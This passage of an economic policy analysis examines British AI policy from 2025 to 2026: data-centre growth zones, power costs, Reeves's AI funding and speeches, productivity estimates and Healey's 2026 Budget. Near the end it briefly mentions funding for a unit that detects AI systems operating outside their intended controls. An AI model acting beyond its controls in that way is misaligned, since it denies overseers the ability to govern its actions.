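Britain has about 2 GW of data-centre capacity, and the government estimates that the country will need about 6 GW by 2030. Five zones of 500 MW each would add 2.5 GW, a little over 60% of the shortfall, and other sites would have to supply the remaining 1.5 GW.

This assumes that every zone reaches 500 MW within about four years. If each reached only the 100 MW planned for Culham's first phase, the zones would add 0.5 GW, an eighth of the extra 4 GW the government estimates the country needs. Some sites could grow well beyond 500 MW, but Culham has no developer even for its first phase.

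Clark and colleagues report that data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity and that their consumption should rise fourfold by 2030, while their capacity only triples. Together, these forecasts imply that data centres will run closer to full load. The sector now draws roughly 0.9 GW on average, less than half of its capacity. Four times that is about 3.6 GW, or 60% of the 6 GW of capacity forecast for 2030. The sector would then use around a tenth of the country's electricity, if total demand stayed the same.

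Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (autumn 2026) is about a machine that may not get enough electricity this decade. This is probably Nscale's data centre at Loughton in Essex. Nscale had promised it for 2026 and, with Microsoft, had billed it as the country's largest AI supercomputer. Loughton is not in a growth zone, so the delay does not count directly against the policy, but the zones were meant to prevent delays of this kind.

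In November Drax announced a £20 billion AI data centre at its North Yorkshire power station, the largest power station in Britain (Stan, 2026, *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station*). The site is also outside the five zones, and the project's announced value is about 70% of what companies have pledged inside them. The plan fits Clifford's view that developers go wherever they can get power soonest, but also suggests that a site with enough power can attract a developer without being a zone.

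### Jobs, power and water

Data centres employ few people once they are built. The Blyth campus should create 400 permanent on-site jobs for £10 billion, or one for every £25 million. Vantage's January 2025 pledge implied one permanent job for roughly every £8 million. The government's larger job totals include construction work and jobs elsewhere in the local economy. Ministers also point to the sector's output. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan cited an estimate by techUK, the industry's trade body, that data centres contribute £4.7 billion a year in gross value added. That is under 0.2% of the economy. Clark and colleagues note that techUK derived the figure from an average of international studies because Britain has no separate statistics for data centres.

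The better argument for a data centre is that its value lies in what other firms do with it, as with a port. But firms can use AI models that run abroad, so the argument has to rest on security of supply or on uses where distance matters. Those benefits do little for the people of Blyth in particular.

Electricity prices are a more immediate obstacle. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank cited by Clark and colleagues, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and more than in other European markets. At full load, a 100 MW data centre uses about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so each extra £10 per megawatt-hour adds nearly £9 million to its annual bill. The discounts for Scotland and the North East should help data centres there, but they don't cover Culham.

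Faster growth also makes the climate targets harder to meet. Operators often respond by signing long-term contracts to buy the output of wind or solar farms. These contracts add clean power only if they get new farms built. Otherwise the data centre claims electricity that someone else would have used, which is why some studies doubt the benefit. The covenant's allowance for gas turbines makes this conflict worse, because it shortens the wait for the grid by burning fossil fuel. For the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026), MPs heard from both the industry and campaigners on these questions in June 2026.

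The amount of water a data centre needs depends on how it cools its machines. Evaporative cooling is efficient but loses a lot of water to the air. Sealed liquid systems use less, though the Oxford Clarion reports that they often rely on PFAS, the pollutants known as "forever chemicals". Sunrise cools its chips with liquid, but it is far too small to show how much water a 500 MW data centre nearby would need. Water use is a sensitive issue in a corridor where the government wants new reservoirs before it can build enough homes.

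Local opposition was growing by the time the government published the covenant. In Oxfordshire, where developers have also proposed data centres at Bicester and Kidlington, the Clarion reported that the plans had "not met with universal local approval". The countryside charity CPRE wants a national pause on construction until the planning rules are updated. At Culham, UKAEA told investors in its 2025 notice that tall trees would hide the data centre completely.

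## How Reeves's argument for AI changed, June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025, Reeves funded the Action Plan with £2 billion for AI over the four years from April 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The money was for the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the new Sovereign AI Unit, university courses and scholarships, and a fund to help firms adopt AI. The £2 billion averages £500 million a year, about 2% of the government's planned capital spending on research and development. Reeves also promised £240 million for the AI Security Institute, the new name of the AI Safety Institute, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service.

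Many of the later announcements repeated earlier funding. A week before the November 2025 Budget, BusinessCloud reported that the Sovereign AI Unit would have almost £500 million. The Spending Review had already funded the unit, so this was probably part of the £2 billion. TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* (2025) described a newer item, a £100 million scheme to buy chips from British AI companies. That left little for the Budget itself, and City AM's *Autumn Budget* asked whether Reeves had made her strongest announcement a week early. In her Budget speech she said that the government could now "buy British" in fields such as AI when national security was at stake, as Greenberg reported.

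In March 2026 the government announced a "record £2.5 billion boost" for AI and quantum computing (*UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*). Four-fifths of it was for quantum technology. The remaining £500 million was the Sovereign AI money from November, so the announcement seems to have contained no new money for AI. A minister told Parliament that the quantum money was worth "up to" £2 billion over the next decade (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026)), or an average of at most £200 million a year.

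The £400 million for chips came in June 2026. According to the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), it is part of the £750 million cost of a supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, and includes the £100 million from November. At most £300 million was therefore new, and perhaps none of it was, because the Spending Review had already promised money to expand that resource. The supercomputer accounts for about two-thirds of the "over £1.1 billion" the government advertised for the whole plan.

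The chip scheme could still be useful without new money. The government promises to buy chips that perform well enough, which gives a start-up a customer to show investors before it has a finished product. For a start-up competing with Nvidia, that commitment may be worth more than a grant of the same size.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The Conservatives announced a separate £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh in October 2023. Labour cancelled it in August 2024, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, saying the previous government had never set the money aside. The Edinburgh project now has a budget of up to £750 million.

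Reeves revived the project in the Spending Review ten months later. She listed it under research and development, separately from the £2 billion for AI, because scientists will also use it for work on medicines, the climate and fusion. The Treasury said it would be the largest supercomputer in the country. On 9 June 2026, nearly two years after the cancellation, the government had yet to ask companies to bid, and Reeves was still promising to open the tender "soon".

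### The Mais Lecture

In January 2025, Reeves treated AI mainly as an industry that needed land and planning permission. In her Mais Lecture on 17 March 2026, she made AI and innovation one of three "big choices" for the economy.

Reeves called AI a general-purpose technology and also "an invention in the very method of invention". Steam power and electricity were general-purpose technologies because almost every industry found a use for them. If AI is another, firms can produce more with the same workers, and output settles at a higher level once most have adopted it. If AI also speeds up research, as the second description implies, growth could stay faster for much longer, because new discoveries would keep coming. Reeves did not estimate how large the effect on research might be.

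Reeves said Britain could take one of three courses. It could ignore AI and let other countries own it, leave it to the market and let "a super-wealthy few" decide who gained, or use an active state to shape the technology and secure some control over it, which she called AI sovereignty. She favoured the third, but hardly anyone argues for the first two as she described them. A more serious alternative would be to buy the best foreign AI and spend public money on helping firms use it. She partly answered this by saying that a domestic AI industry was part of national resilience, and that Britain could not "own the whole stack", meaning every layer from chips to applications.

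Her strategy had four parts:

- **Compute:** enough data centres to protect sensitive data, withstand shocks from abroad and support British users.
- **Competing where Britain is strong:** applications, chip design and cyber security, with help from the Sovereign AI Unit, government purchasing and limits on the clauses that stop workers from joining a rival firm.
- **Adoption:** the fastest in the G7, in companies and public services.
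- **Jobs:** training for as many as ten million workers, and a new AI Economics Institute to track what AI does to employment and productivity.

Reeves still backed data centres, but added that they "are not an end in themselves" and that it mattered more to find the parts of the supply chain where Britain could win. She even discussed the growth zones in her section on adoption, as places where the government was paying to help local firms use AI. This brought her closer to Clifford's emphasis on adoption.

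Adoption and sovereignty can conflict, though. A firm that wants to adopt AI quickly will buy the best tools it can find, and most of those are American. Fast adoption could therefore make Britain more dependent on foreign suppliers, at least until British ones catch up. Reeves proposed to build a "sovereign edge" in a few fields rather than shut foreign suppliers out of the market, but she did not say how much dependence she would accept for the sake of faster adoption.

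### The summit and the Mansion House

Reeves went into more detail on adoption three months later. In her 9 June speech, transcribed in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, she said that adoption was "where the biggest gains lie" and named three obstacles: poor access to data, uncertainty about regulation, and the difficulty of turning inventions into products.

She had a measure for each. The government would invest in ways to share data. A new advisory AI Growth Lab would bring regulators together to explain how existing rules apply to AI, starting with legal services, and a law in the autumn would let companies test products that the rules currently forbid. To bring products to market, she promised to modernise the payments system for payments that AI agents make on a customer's behalf. She also published adoption plans for individual industries. By then the Sovereign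 AI Unit, which opened in April, had bought stakes in three companies and given computing power to six. That was quick for a new unit, but tiny relative to the whole economy.

At the summit Reeves also launched the AI Economics Institute, a joint body of the Treasury and the technology department. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT who was already one of the government's AI ambassadors. British companies agreed to give the institute data, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to share what they know about how people use AI. Those three firms have the best records of AI use, but they also gain if the government concludes that AI is good for productivity, so the institute will need other data to check theirs.

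Reeves's last Mansion House speech, on 14 July, said less about AI and put more emphasis on security. In *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*, Reeves (2026) called AI crucial to national security and promised "a serious plan on AI sovereignty", but gave no estimate of what it would add to growth. She had told the summit that she would publish an AI adoption plan for financial services that day. She did not mention it in the speech, though the Treasury may have released it separately.

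### How much growth?

Reeves gave her main estimate at the June summit, where she said the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. The top of this range is a little below the IMF's 1.5 points, and this time Reeves also gave the bottom.

OECD economists published the range in a 2025 study of the G7. They combined experimental measurements of how much AI improves people's work on particular tasks with estimates of how much of each industry's work AI could help with and how many firms would use it within ten years. Britain's estimates are relatively high because finance and other office-based services make up a large share of its economy. The top of the range assumes fast adoption and AI more capable than the systems of the time. AI has since improved so quickly that fast adoption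 now looks like the weaker assumption, which supports Reeves's decision to concentrate on adoption.

Reeves said that the gain could mean "up to £140 billion of additional economic output by 2035". This is a fairly cautious figure given the OECD's range, although "up to" makes it sound like the best case. The British economy produces about £3 trillion a year. An extra 0.4 points of growth a year for ten years would make it about 4% bigger. That would be roughly £140 billion a year by 2035 if the economy otherwise grew at its usual slow pace. An extra 1.3 points would make it almost 14% bigger, adding more than £400 billion a year. The £140 billion therefore matches the bottom of the range if it is a yearly figure, and is lower than either end implies if it is a total for the decade. Officials may have assumed that the gains would arrive slowly, but Reeves did not explain the calculation.

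Other economists expect less. The 0.1 to 0.5% a year that Bellon and colleagues cited was for total factor productivity. By a common rule of thumb, output per hour rises about one and a half times as fast as that once firms have invested to match. That gives 0.15 to 0.75 points a year, which overlaps only with the lower half of the OECD's range. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than about 0.7% over a whole decade. Johnson, who chairs Reeves's institute, shared the Nobel prize with Acemoglu and has written books with him, so he knows the sceptical case well. But Acemoglu assumed that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years, which looks much too low for the AI of 2026.

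The British evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew by more than 2% in 2025, and that business investment has risen by 7.5% since the 2024 election. That productivity growth was well above the 1% or so a year that the Office for Budget Responsibility forecast for the medium term in November 2025. But GDP grew by well under 2%, so the economy must have used less labour. Productivity can rise because workers produce more, or because firms shed their least productive jobs. One year's figures are not enough to tell how much of the rise, if any, came from AI.

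Adoption figures also make AI an unlikely explanation for most of it. In the autumn of 2025, 23% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that they used some form of AI, up from 9% two years earlier. The share is probably higher now. But the survey counts a shop that drafts its emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its operations around AI, and productivity gains on the OECD's scale depend on much more use of the second kind.

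### Fastest in the G7

Reeves set no measure, starting point or deadline for her goal of the fastest AI adoption in the G7. The fastest country could be the one where use is growing most quickly or the one where the largest share of firms already use AI. A country that starts from almost nothing can easily have the fastest growth while still having the lowest use.

The national surveys are also difficult to compare. Britain's statisticians ask firms whether they currently use AI. The European Union's surveys cover only firms with at least ten employees and ask about a list of specific technologies, while the US Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks. These differences could change which country ranks first. Records from AI companies would allow a more consistent comparison, but only for their own products, and many workers use AI without their employer knowing. A fair test would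 need the same questions in all seven countries, including how much of a firm's work involves AI. Until then, ministers can declare Reeves's target met on whichever measure suits them.

### What she said about risk

Reeves talked most about jobs. In the Mais Lecture she said she understood people's fears about work and that there would be "bumps in the road". Her answer was training and an institute to help the government act if workers were losing out. On unequal gains, she warned about the "super-wealthy few" but proposed no new tax or other way to redistribute the profits from AI.

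Reeves's main reason for seeking AI sovereignty was to avoid relying too heavily on other countries. She wanted enough computing power at home to do this, and British companies at important points in the supply chain. At the June summit she also said that AI was changing cyber security and that every business had to play its part. She promised a national plan of action on cyber security later that month, and support for chips designed to resist attacks.

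She did not mention loss of control over AI systems, or their use to cause a catastrophe, in any of the three speeches. This is not evidence that she dismissed those dangers, because the speeches were about the economy, another department was responsible for AI safety, and she may have discussed the subject elsewhere. She had also funded the AI Security Institute, which studies such risks.

### The critics

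Wilkes responded to the Mais Lecture for the Institute for Government in *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic*. He liked the AI plan's ambition and its range, from infrastructure to government purchasing, but thought it was too early for a verdict. He wrote that Labour was too fond of creating new bodies, and that "setting up an institute, council or fund for X" did not mean X would happen. The AI Economics Institute is open to this criticism because it can measure job losses but has no power to prevent them.

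Wilkes also thought it unrealistic to promise that everyone would share in the gains. He asked readers to imagine a Labour politician of the early 2000s saying the same about the internet. He argued that new technology always hurts some people, and that a government that tries to protect everybody may slow the changes that produce growth. He traced the problem to securonomics, which he thought hid the conflict between a dynamic economy and a secure one.

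At the summit in June, Reeves returned to the subject without naming him. She said she was not naive about the challenges, and that an active state could ensure "that the gains are shared broadly". That repeats the promise but doesn't settle the disagreement. Wilkes is surely right that no government can protect every job, but a government can affect how many people lose out and for how long, through retraining, benefits and how fast it automates its own services. Her case would have been stronger if she had said which losses the state would compensate people for.

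Industry complained that the government had not gone far enough on sovereignty. Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, reported that technology executives warned days before the October 2026 Budget that Britain risked a dangerous dependence on foreign companies without a comprehensive strategy. Reeves had set out four parts of a strategy seven months earlier, but the executives evidently did not think it was enough.

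### Healey's Treasury

By then they were addressing a different Chancellor. Starmer's government ended in July 2026, and John Healey became Chancellor under a new prime minister. Reeves remained the MP for Leeds West and Pudsey. Healey (2026), in *Budget 2026 speech*, praised her for fiscal discipline, investment, shorter NHS waiting lists and lower child poverty, but his tribute did not mention AI.

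He still kept most of her AI policy. On 31 August he launched competitions for British start-ups to sell AI to the NHS, the armed forces and other public bodies, under a £100 million Sovereign AI scheme (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). The companies can receive some of the money upfront and keep the rights to what they invent. He also planned to let other G7 countries share information and evidence with the AI Economics Institute, which might eventually let Britain compare AI adoption across the G7.

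The larger change came in a package he announced on 24 October. It included £165 million for defences against biological threats, £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems and £60 million for cyber defence, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the listed items at £621 million in total, so these four security programmes received two-thirds of that sum. The Sovereign AI Fund got an extra £60 million.

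Healey also had to respond to more immediate fears about work, as Barclays had just announced 5,000 job cuts in an efficiency drive that involved AI. He promised an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind" and £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the AI Economics Institute would get an extra £23 million over three years. This is generous for a research body, but it pays for research on job losses, not help for the people who lose their jobs.

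By Budget day, 28 October, the total had passed £700 million. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the additions included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Healey was now funding protection against a form of the loss of control that Reeves had not mentioned in her three speeches. The Treasury still cited the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 points, but added a warning about online safety and national security. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the firm Valliance, welcomed the attention to safety but said businesses needed clearer guidance. The lack of it was much the same obstacle to adoption that Reeves had promised in June to remove.
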